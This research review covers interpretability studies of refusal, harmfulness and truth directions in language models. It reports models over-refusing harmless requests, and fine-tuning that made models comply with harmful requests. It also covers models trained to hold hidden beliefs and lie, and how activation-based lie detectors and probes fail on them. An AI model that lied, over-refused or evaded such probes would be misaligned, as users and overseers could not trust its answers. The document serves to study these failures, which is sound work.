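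Removing this direction from the activations stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that the direction was chosen by testing whether removing it stopped refusals, which is a stronger standard than choosing the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests.

Later work found that refusal is less uniform than this suggests. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reviews a study that extracted separate directions for eleven categories of refusal. Steering along any of them produced refusals about equally well, but the refusals differed in wording and tone.

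The direction, which is the difference between the two averages, could still represent harm, refusal or both, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Many researchers assumed that removing the direction made a model treat the request as harmless. Checking this requires harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

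### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues collected such requests for three open models, Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-instruct-8B and Qwen2-instruct-7B. The harmful requests came from the public collections AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench. Most of the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, but those that the models refused came from XSTest.

Zhao and colleagues read the activations at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last of the markers that chat software adds after it. These markers show that the user has finished and the assistant's reply comes next. Both positions carry information about the whole request. They had reason to suspect that the markers matter for refusal. When they left the markers out, the share of AdvBench requests refused fell from 96 to 59 percent in Llama 3, and by 15 to 17 percentage points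 in the other two models.

At each position, they calculated the average activation for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then took a request with activation h and compared its similarity to the two averages:

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

The cosine, cos, is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A positive s means the request is nearer the refused harmful requests. The cases in which the model misbehaved are the informative ones, and the table shows where they fell on average.

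| Position | Harmful but accepted | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | Near the refused harmful requests | Near the accepted harmless requests |
| End of the added markers | Near the accepted harmless requests | Near the refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. By the end of the markers that follow the request, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in later layers. They also tested neighbouring positions, and the last token of the request was the only one where both harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused grouped by harm in all three models.

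Next they computed a *harmfulness direction* from the activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the end of the markers. The two were nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 percent of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 percent. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models. The researchers couldn't tell from refusals alone whether the two directions did different things, so they needed a task in which harm and refusal require opposite words.

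In the *reply inversion task*, the request is followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and the model must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request about killing the lights, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Steering should change the answer to "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the request as harmful, but should leave it as "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

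| Steering | Harmless request (normally "No") | Harmful request (normally "Certainly") |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness direction, added for harmless requests and subtracted for harmful ones | Changes to "Certainly" | Changes to "No" |
| Refusal direction, added for harmless requests and subtracted for harmful ones | Mostly stays "No" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

This is good evidence that the models distinguish harm from refusal, but the comparison isn't quite even. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also adapted the question to each model, since a small model sometimes answered the original request instead.

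Two of the other questions were whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing and whether it conflicted with ethical standards. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answers to these much as it changed the answers to the question about harm. If the direction represented only likely injury, steering might be expected to affect the answers about harm more than those about ethics. The direction may therefore represent something broader, such as badness in general, or the model may treat the three questions as equivalent.

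These models may also have several concepts of harm, perhaps close to the categories of a written policy. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harm directions for different categories of risk in Qwen2. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. For harmful requests in this category, subtracting the category's own harm direction changed the answer to "No" every time, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so only 32 percent of the time. These results could also mean that each direction carries information about its topic as well as about harm.

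Zhao and colleagues then trained models on between 50 and 400 examples in which the assistant complied with harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but their activations at the end of these requests still fell among those for harmful ones. If the concept of harm depended on the refusal label, changing the label might have changed the concept. But the training also left the refusal direction largely intact, so the result may show only that a few hundred examples are too few to remove either the concept or the direction. The researchers also found that some attempts to trick models into complying weakened the signs of refusal but often left the signs of harm. Persuasive rewording, however, sometimes made the activations resemble those for harmless requests as well.

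### Later replications

Several studies in 2026 found the same separation in other models. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ in certain layers across five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests differed most clearly in the middle layers of a multilingual model, though still weakly. The change that produced a refusal came later and was nearly at right angles to this difference.

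The steering result is less secure. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding the harm direction reversed 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 percent in the first attempt. But in a repeat with matched steering strength and random directions for comparison, it reversed none and pushed the replies towards "safe".

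Reblitz-Richardson also tested which information refusal depends on. He took pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements and copied activations from one into the other, but only along directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. In Olmo 3, copying 16 such directions carried over 66 percent of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal, about as much as copying a single harm direction did. In Llama 3.1 the figures were 79 and 85 percent. Refusal seems to draw on much broader moral information in Llama than in Olmo. The Olmo result comes from 42 pairs, and an interval for the size of the contrast included zero.

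The same study used the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 to see when these directions formed. The moral directions were almost complete by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model. This counts against the idea that a model's moral concepts come from refusals, since the concepts formed first. This result doesn't show whether those concepts are about injuries, opinions or rules.

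### Who chose the harmful examples

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from the refusal label, but not from human judgement, written rules or the wording of the requests. Their requests counted as harmful because the people who assembled AdvBench and the other collections judged them harmful, perhaps with a list of categories to fill. A direction that separates these requests from Alpaca's harmless ones could therefore track likely injury, the curators' opinion, a typical policy, or the way people phrase requests when writing examples of harmful ones.

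Later studies often keep the same standard, so they share its mistakes. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) builds its refusal direction from 450 AdvBench and 450 Alpaca requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses a benchmark's harmful and harmless labels to measure how well models represent harm in different languages.

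A probe that seems to detect harm may well be detecting wording instead. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from benign requests. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on requests from the same collections as the training data, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95 percent accurate. The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of malicious requests and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless sentences as malicious. Most of these errors disappeared when a language model rephrased the same harmless content. The probes also classed 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's harmless questions as malicious.

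Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on XSTest, where harmless questions with alarming words fell among the harmless requests. The two groups read different layers, but their choice of examples probably also contributed. Wang and colleagues trained their probes with ordinary instructions and questions as the benign examples. Zhao and colleagues' harmless examples included XSTest questions that the models had answered, which would make the resulting direction less sensitive to words such as "kill". The same model can yield a better or worse "harm" direction depending on which examples researchers include.

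The classifier that Zhao and colleagues built from their harm scores shows a similar dependence. On an OpenAI dataset of harmful messages, many of which are statements rather than requests, the Qwen2 version detected between 20 and 51 percent, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from that dataset raised this to between 83 and 95 percent. The Llama 2 version detected more than 79 percent without the added examples, but on another dataset it correctly classed only 35 percent of safe messages as safe, so it may just have classed messages as harmful too readily.

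Even punctuation could matter, because the harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the request. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which token came last explained how strongly requests matched a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. If most harmless examples end in a full stop and most harmful ones don't, a direction can separate them by punctuation alone.

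*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that inserting harm-related words made eight models refuse more often. Steering against a single direction in each model removed between 41 and 92 percent of the increase, while steering against random directions had almost no effect. The effect of such words could explain the refused question about the lights, but a model that refuses because of a word might still represent the request as harmless.

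### Requests that would decide it

The closest existing test varies wording and consequences separately. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) built 600 requests, each with a background sentence and a question. The background sounds either alarming or innocent, and answering the question is either dangerous or safe. In two of the four combinations, the wording doesn't match the consequences.

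All 12 models tested made many errors on both safe requests that sounded alarming and dangerous requests that sounded innocent. Llama-3-8B refused 65 percent of these safe requests and answered 18 percent of the dangerous ones. Gemma-3-12B refused 18 percent of the safe requests and answered 69 percent of the dangerous ones. Models that made fewer errors of one type generally made more of the other, as one would expect if they differed mainly in caution rather than in how well they judged consequences.

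Wu and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, using only requests whose wording and consequences agreed, so the training did not teach it which to follow. When they tested it on requests where the two disagreed, the probe followed the consequences almost perfectly in the middle layers, but did worse in early and late layers. The model therefore had information about the danger of answering that it did not fully use in its refusals.

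This is the best evidence so far that a harm-related state tracks something other than alarming words. But GPT-4o wrote the requests to specification and people reviewed them, so the label "dangerous" still reflects the judgement of a model and some reviewers. The dangerous questions also asked for different things from the safe ones, so a probe could have learned which subjects are usually dangerous. To separate consequences from judgement, researchers need requests that ordinary reviewers would misjudge.

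Changing "six-month-old" to "six-year-old" in the question about honey gives such a pair. The change removes the danger of botulism but keeps the sentence's structure and last word. A lay rater who doesn't know about botulism would call both versions harmless, a typical policy covers neither, and models usually refuse neither. Similar pairs could vary each of the other candidates.

| Pair | What differs | What stays nearly the same |
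|---|---|---|
| Honey for a six-month-old, or for a six-year-old | Likely injury | Lay raters' judgement, policy, refusals |
| Letting a child swim straight after lunch, or straight after school | Judgement of raters who believe the old warning about cramp | Likely injury, policy, refusals |
| The joke about baldness, under a policy that forbids it or one that allows it | Policy category | Likely injury, raters' judgement |
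| A question about growing tulips, before and after training the model to refuse such questions | Refusal label | Likely injury, raters' judgement, policy |

A state that tracks likely injury should change in the honey row and stay much the same in the other three. One that tracks lay opinion should change in the swimming row. Researchers would need hundreds of such pairs and would have to check separately that the model has the relevant information, such as the danger of infant botulism.

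They should also record more than refusals. The right response to the honey question is a warning, which a model could give without refusing anything. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, uses separate judgements of whether a response recognised the danger and whether it withheld help. It calls a refusal *blind* if the response shows no sign of having recognised the danger. Under this scoring, a refusal to discuss babies' food at all would not count as evidence that the model knows about botulism.

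For the joke and for insults generally, it is much harder to vary the likely injury while holding people's judgement fixed, because their reactions are a large part of the injury. Injury and judgement can still differ when the people who rate a message are not the people it would hurt. *ModelCitizens* classes a message as missed harm when members of the targeted group see harm in it and outsiders don't, and such messages would make useful test items. If a model trained on outsiders' labels had a state that followed the members' judgement, that would be some evidence that the state represents the injury rather than the raters' opinion. The model could also have learned the members' views from their writing, so the test would work best on messages whose effects researchers had measured without asking for ratings.

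## Honesty, truth and what people believe to be true

Honesty depends on what the model itself believes, while approval and harm do not. To judge whether an answer is harmful, a rater needs to know facts about the world, such as whether honey is dangerous for babies. To judge whether it is honest, she needs to know what the model believes, which she can't tell from the answer alone. The model may say something false by mistake, or it may try to deceive by saying something it believes is false but that happens to be true. "Belief" here means what the model represents as true, whether or not it is conscious.

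### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant which desert is the largest in the world. Geographers define deserts by their low rainfall and snowfall, so the answer is Antarctica. The assistant has confused the two polar deserts, which are nearly the same size, and believes the answer is the Arctic. The rater once read that the Empty Quarter in Arabia is the largest unbroken sand desert, but misremembers it as the largest desert of any kind. Most people would say the Sahara.

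| Answer | What it matches | Truthful | Honest | Rater approves | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | The fact | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Arctic | The model's belief | No | Yes | No | No |
| The Empty Quarter | The rater's belief | No | No | Yes | No |
| The Sahara | Common opinion | No | No | No | Yes |

An answer is honest here if the assistant considers it the most probable, so the only honest answer is false, and the rater would mark it down. If the assistant said "Antarctica", perhaps because it expected a geographer to read the answer, its answer would be true by accident. An evaluation simulator familiar with this rater would say "the Empty Quarter". On most questions, such as the capital of France, all four columns agree.

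Asking raters to choose the more honest answer would not solve this. A rater would probably choose the answer that matched her own belief or sounded more candid. Expert raters would produce better labels for truthfulness, but not necessarily for honesty. A geographer, for example, would reward "Antarctica" even though this assistant doesn't believe it. Her labels might eventually correct its belief, which would make the answer honest, but they might also just teach it what geographers like to hear.

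An honesty label should record whether an answer matches what the model believes, and that can also change during training. Honey is dangerous to babies whatever happens to the model, but an answer that was honest when the rater read it may no longer match the model's beliefs a month later. Some answers come from a different model. The Olmo 3 preference pairs, for example, drew on a pool of 23 models, and a sincere answer from one of them could contradict what Olmo represents as true.

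Researchers who need examples of lies usually infer what the model believes from its other answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its examples from Liars' Bench, a dataset of conversations. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the instructions changed what the model said and not what it believed. Evidence from inside the model could help check that assumption. Most attempts to find such evidence have looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones.

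### Searching for truth without labels

People make mistakes when they label data, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's latent knowledge without using labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

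loss = [ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + [ min(p⁺, p⁻) ]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that gives both texts an uninformative probability of 0.5, which results in a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The search answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the search's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations therefore seemed to keep information that the model's answers no longer reflected.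 However, the search doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate, which requires knowing some correct answers.

A more serious difficulty is that opinions can be consistent too. Someone who is certain that the Sahara is the largest desert gives that claim a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0, so the loss is zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can also achieve zero loss using any feature h that gives each question a value of 0 or 1, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, one probability is 1 and the other is 0 for every question, so both terms of the loss are zero.

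The proof shows that such probes would score perfectly, but it doesn't show that they can be simple or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the search on film reviews, using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and in many runs the probe sorted the prompts by that word without error.

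They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copied, and gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A subtler version used short texts on various topics, and the prompt described Alice's general outlook without stating her view of each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the search's runs still produced probes that predicted her opinion. These runs differed from the others only in their random starting values.

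The activations contained information about both the review and Alice's opinion, and the search found whichever was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is their wording, so the search finds the next most prominent difference. Burns and colleagues had implicitly assumed this would be knowledge. If a model strongly represented what its evaluator would think, the search could return that instead, with an equally low loss. An instruction-tuned model gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times, so models differ in how easily the search picks up an opinion instead.

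### Training a probe on simple facts

Probes trained on labelled statements can also pick up the wrong property, as B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued about earlier probes in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023). Marks and Tegmark recount in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that those probes failed even on basic statements, such as ones containing "not". A probe that rates both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true may have learned only that the two names go together.

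Marks and Tegmark responded with datasets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with their negations or opposites. They recorded the activations at the end of each statement, then subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones to get a *truth direction*. Others later used the same method to find a direction for refusal.

In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95 percent accuracy. The two subjects share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have detected something fairly general. The 13-billion-parameter model's activations still separated true from false in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", whereas in the larger model, the direction was the same for both.

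They also steered the models. The prompt gave a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE and then a new one for the model to mark. If D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect of adding the direction to false statements is

effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 1 means that the model marks false statements TRUE as confidently as it marks true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction calculated from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85, and 0.97 for the reverse change, from true to false. A direction found by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about equally well. The model's answers therefore depended on something close to the direction that Marks and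 Tegmark calculated.

Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements so that the model would almost certainly know whether they were true, but most people know that too. They acknowledge that they therefore can't distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", a point they credit to Levinstein and Herrmann. Statements that many people get wrong would have been more informative, such as "The Sahara is the largest desert in the world" (Antarctica is larger).

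*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reviews a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, because truth is represented in two dimensions rather than one, and one of them depends on whether the statement is negative. A probe can still detect truth if it is trained on both kinds of statement, but it may mislead if it is trained on only one.

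### What Darwin would have said

Outdated science helps separate truth from belief. In 1882, Charles Darwin would have agreed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves, but physicists no longer believe this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used claims like this to test whether a model that plays Darwin also comes to represent his beliefs as true.

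The experiment used 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Herodotus and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. *Era-believed* statements are false today, but the character would have accepted them. *Era-false* statements are also false and cover similar topics, but the character would have rejected them. Comparing the two categories varies what the character would have believed while holding fixed whether the statements are true today.

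Sturgeon and colleagues used several methods to make Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B take on the characters. Sometimes they used a prompt that described the character or listed biographical facts. In *persona fine-tuning*, they trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. In *Open Character Training*, they used direct preference optimisation to make the model favour in-character answers over its own, then trained it on the character's self-descriptions. For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice to produce *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow task.

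After persona fine-tuning, 98.4 percent of Llama's answers to questions about its identity were in character, according to an AI judge. To test whether the fine-tuning had changed the model's representation of truth, Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

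They also tested how firmly the models held the false claims. In one test, after the model stated a false claim, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
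| Open Character Training | 0.124, relative to era-false statements | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning thus changed Llama's answers much more than the probe's scores. After fine-tuning, falsehoods believed in the character's era scored 0.43 on average, while statements true both then and now scored 0.86. When challenged, the model maintained 64.9 percent of these true statements. It often withdrew the character's false claims while staying in character.

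The figure of 0.05 is for outdated beliefs such as the aether, whereas 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. Emergent misalignment moved false statements about ordinary facts by only 0.01. The misaligned models also maintained false claims of every kind, including plain factual errors, so part of their persistence was a general tendency to keep to their answers. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference in Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one version to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace and used the same number of examples, 7,049, to produce a misaligned version. The first moved by 0.17 and the second by 0.44.

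Playing a character had some effect on the probe. When a prompt described the character, scores fell for every category, but they fell less for era-believed statements (by 0.91, in the probe's original units) than for era-false ones (by 1.88). Some of this difference seems to come from reading old-fashioned material in general. The gap between the two categories was 0.88 when the prompt contained biographical facts about the character, 0.67 when the facts were about other characters and 0.33 when they were unrelated encyclopedia facts.

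### Endorsement and a rotating direction

Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, which differ in whether the character would endorse them. The probe was 95.2 percent accurate, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. Two random directions in the same space would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02.

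The truth probe's scores support the same conclusion. On average it gave −1.10 to era-believed statements, −0.97 to era-false ones and 0.41 to those that were true in both periods. If it detected whether educated people had ever believed a claim, era-believed statements should have scored higher than era-false ones, but they scored slightly lower. The evidence that the other probe detects endorsement is weaker, because Claude wrote the two kinds of falsehood from different instructions, which for one kind included inventing historical events. A probe could therefore have separated them partly by style.

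This is good evidence that a model can represent what is true separately from what a past thinker would have accepted, but not that it separates truth from what people believe now. The instructions defined false statements by modern scientific or historical consensus, so the facts and present expert opinion agree on every item. In the desert example, the test would distinguish the correct answer, Antarctica, from a medieval traveller's answer, but not from the answer in today's encyclopedias.

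Fine-tuning can also change the truth direction itself. In layer 56 of Llama, the cosine between the directions before and after training was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training. The 0.97 reported in the paper's discussion for persona fine-tuning, in contrast to 0.58 for emergent misalignment, comes from layer 30. The gap is smaller when both values come from the same layer.

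A probe fitted before training may therefore misread the model afterwards, but a new probe could learn another property that now correlates with the labels. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues scored the misaligned models with both the original and new probes. For claims that deny historical atrocities, Llama's shift was 0.48 with the original probe and 0.29 with a new one, so the rotation doesn't account for the whole shift.

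### A character is not a rater

Darwin's opinions are a poor substitute for a rater's because they never determined which of the model's answers training reinforced. The model learned about Darwin from text, as a person with particular beliefs, and can describe those beliefs without adopting them. A rater's beliefs affect the model only through labels, which don't record her name or her reasons. Alice is more like Darwin than a rater in this respect, since the prompt names her and states her opinion.

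Open Character Training is closer to training on ratings because it teaches the model to prefer one answer to another. At layer 56 of Llama, it moved falsehoods that people of the era believed 0.201 towards "true" relative to falsehoods they rejected, compared with −0.029 for persona fine-tuning. After this training, Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. But the researchers still told the model which character to play during testing, and the preferred answers imitated a character rather than recording anyone's judgement of the facts.

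Training without a character can have a clearer effect. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four matched sets of documents about why people use AI assistants. In one set most users want to help others, in another most want to exploit them, and the other two describe people who mainly pursue their own legitimate goals or simply want to finish a task. The documents look like news articles, research papers and forum threads, and either present the motive as an established finding or take it for granted.

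Kumar and colleagues fitted a truth direction to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish words, and applied it unchanged to the copies. Each copy represented the claims from its own documents as more true than the competing claims, and the result held when the researchers negated the claims. At most one of the four accounts can be right about the predominant motive, so in at least three copies the direction matched the documents rather than the facts. This result is expected if the direction tracks what the model believes.

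The two experiments also differ in how much the original model had learned about the subject. Llama was trained on a great deal of text about why physicists abandoned the aether, whereas the motives of AI users are much less settled. Sturgeon and colleagues cite work by Stewart Slocum and others in which fine-tuning gave models false beliefs that behaved like real knowledge, though beliefs that contradicted basic facts about the world remained fragile. A rater's mistake about an obscure drug interaction may therefore change a model's beliefs more easily than a mistake about the capital of France. Neither experiment tests this directly, because neither trained a model on the choices of mistaken raters.

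### Likely text, coherent text and reliable sources

A truth direction might also represent how probable a piece of text is. People write more true sentences than false ones about where cities are, so truth and probability are usually correlated. Negation can reverse this correlation. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. In two of Marks and Tegmark's negated datasets, the correlations between truth and probability were −0.63 and −0.89. Probes that they trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some negated datasets, so a truth direction that classifies those datasets accurately must represent more than probability.

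However, steering the 13-billion-parameter model along the direction for likely text also changed its true-or-false answers. The effects, 0.70 and 0.54, were weaker than those of the best truth direction but still substantial. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the dataset they used for steering.

Coherence is harder to rule out. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model on text that grouped true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones. Whether the earlier statements were true therefore helped predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction. Experiments with ordinary pretrained models supported the same pattern.

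A direction that forms in this way could mean "this belongs with text whose facts are right" or "this fits with the text so far". Burns and colleagues' misleading prompts give some evidence against the second meaning. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer would have fit the text better, but the search still found the right ones. However, that result comes from one older model, and a long, consistent body of false text, such as a conspiracy website, might still mislead a probe.

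*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to recognise reliable sources. No writer is right about everything, but reliable writers may have similar styles and report some of the same facts. A model could therefore group them into a "truthful persona" and represent whether a text comes from that group.

They tested part of this idea by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early open model, on true answers to questions that often attract popular misconceptions. Human judges then rated 58.0 percent of its answers to unrelated questions as truthful, up from 31.7 percent. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help. The improvement could partly reflect a habit of saying "no", which is often the right answer in this dataset. On a second set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54.2 to 59.4 percent, which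 is within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is more revealing about what such a concept would refer to. They invented mathematical operators, gave each two possible meanings, and randomly chose one of the two to count as true. For example, the true result of applying an operator to 3 and 2 might be 5 and the false result 1. They then trained a small model on equations from several imaginary writers. In one version, two writers were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In the other, each writer was right about different operators.

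A probe could predict whether the model would give a true answer, but this was harder when no group of writers was consistently reliable. Nothing outside the text made one meaning true, so "true" could only refer to what the reliable group tended to write. A language model's concept of truth could in principle have formed the same way. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field accept.

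The desert question can separate only some of these explanations. If a model scored "The Sahara is the largest desert in the world" well below the same sentence about Antarctica, its truth direction probably wouldn't be tracking common opinion or the sentence's frequency. But it could still be tracking reliable sources, since encyclopedias list Antarctica as the largest. To separate reliable sources from facts, researchers could use claims that experts corrected only after the model's training text ended. The model would also need enough evidence to have worked out the correction itself, because otherwise a low score for the new answer would show only that the model didn't know it.

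### When belief and answer disagree

Even when a good truth probe disagrees with a model's answer, the model is not necessarily lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the answer was uncertain. In other cases, probes and answers were each better on different questions. Only one of three datasets contained a substantial number of cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. If the assistant's activations slightly favoured Antarctica while its answer favoured the Arctic, it might have two unreliable ways of reaching an answer.

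Lying that results from training is a harder test for lie detectors than lying on instruction. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The models' written reasoning revealed these beliefs, which also carried over to new tasks. When 31 ordinary models lied because a prompt gave them a motive, detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Some of this drop could be because the truth direction rotates during training, as it did in Sturgeon and colleagues' models.

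Only an AI judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when truthful and lying cases were weighted equally. Cooney attributes this success partly to how he verified the models' beliefs, which favoured models that wrote them down. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

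## Testing with data in which raters, labels and facts disagree

Researchers can't tell from correct labels whether a model follows the facts or its raters, so they need items on which the two differ. A *crossed design* is a dataset in which the fact, the rater's judgement and the label vary independently. For example, researchers training a model to classify medicines as safe or unsafe to take with lithium could build the data in four steps.

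1. Pharmacologists establish the right answers to several thousand questions.
2. Lay raters answer the same questions, and the researchers keep their answers.
3. The researchers turn the raters' answers into labels by a procedure that changes some of them predictably. A pharmacist checks every question about a prescription medicine and overrules the rater if she is wrong, while a faulty program records every medicine with a brand name as unsafe.
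4. The model trains on the labels, and the researchers hold back some questions of every kind for the test.

Each question has only two possible answers, so at least two of the three links must agree, which leaves three kinds of disagreement. In a *fact conflict*, the fact differs from both the judgement and the label. In a *judgement conflict*, the rater was wrong but the pharmacist corrected the label. In a *label conflict*, the rater was right but the program changed her answer. The table shows how a model would answer if it followed one link perfectly.

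| Is it safe with lithium? | Kind of item | Follows facts | Follows raters | Follows labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | All agree | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Ibuprofen, which the pharmacist doesn't check | Fact conflict | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| A thiazide (a prescription water tablet) | Judgement conflict | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Paracetamol under a brand name | Label conflict | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

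The ibuprofen question alone can't distinguish a model that follows raters from one that follows labels, because both answer "safe". Even with all four questions, a model that called every medicine safe would appear to follow the raters. Researchers therefore need examples of each kind of conflict in both directions, including harmless medicines that lay people wrongly fear.

Each concept needs a different test design. If the question is whether a particular rater approved of an answer, her judgement is the fact, so only the label can differ from it. For harm, researchers can use the questions about honey and swimming, where lay opinion conflicts with the likelihood of injury. For honesty, they also have to find out what the model believes.

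The test questions are new, so the model has no labels to copy. Researchers can therefore tell a model that follows labels from one that follows raters only if the errors in recording the raters' judgements follow a rule that the model can learn. If the errors were random, the two models would give the same answers. The rule about brand names lets the model predict a label that differs from the judgement. Researchers could instead test the model on its training questions, but then it might just remember their labels.

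### Leaving conflicts out, or adding them gradually

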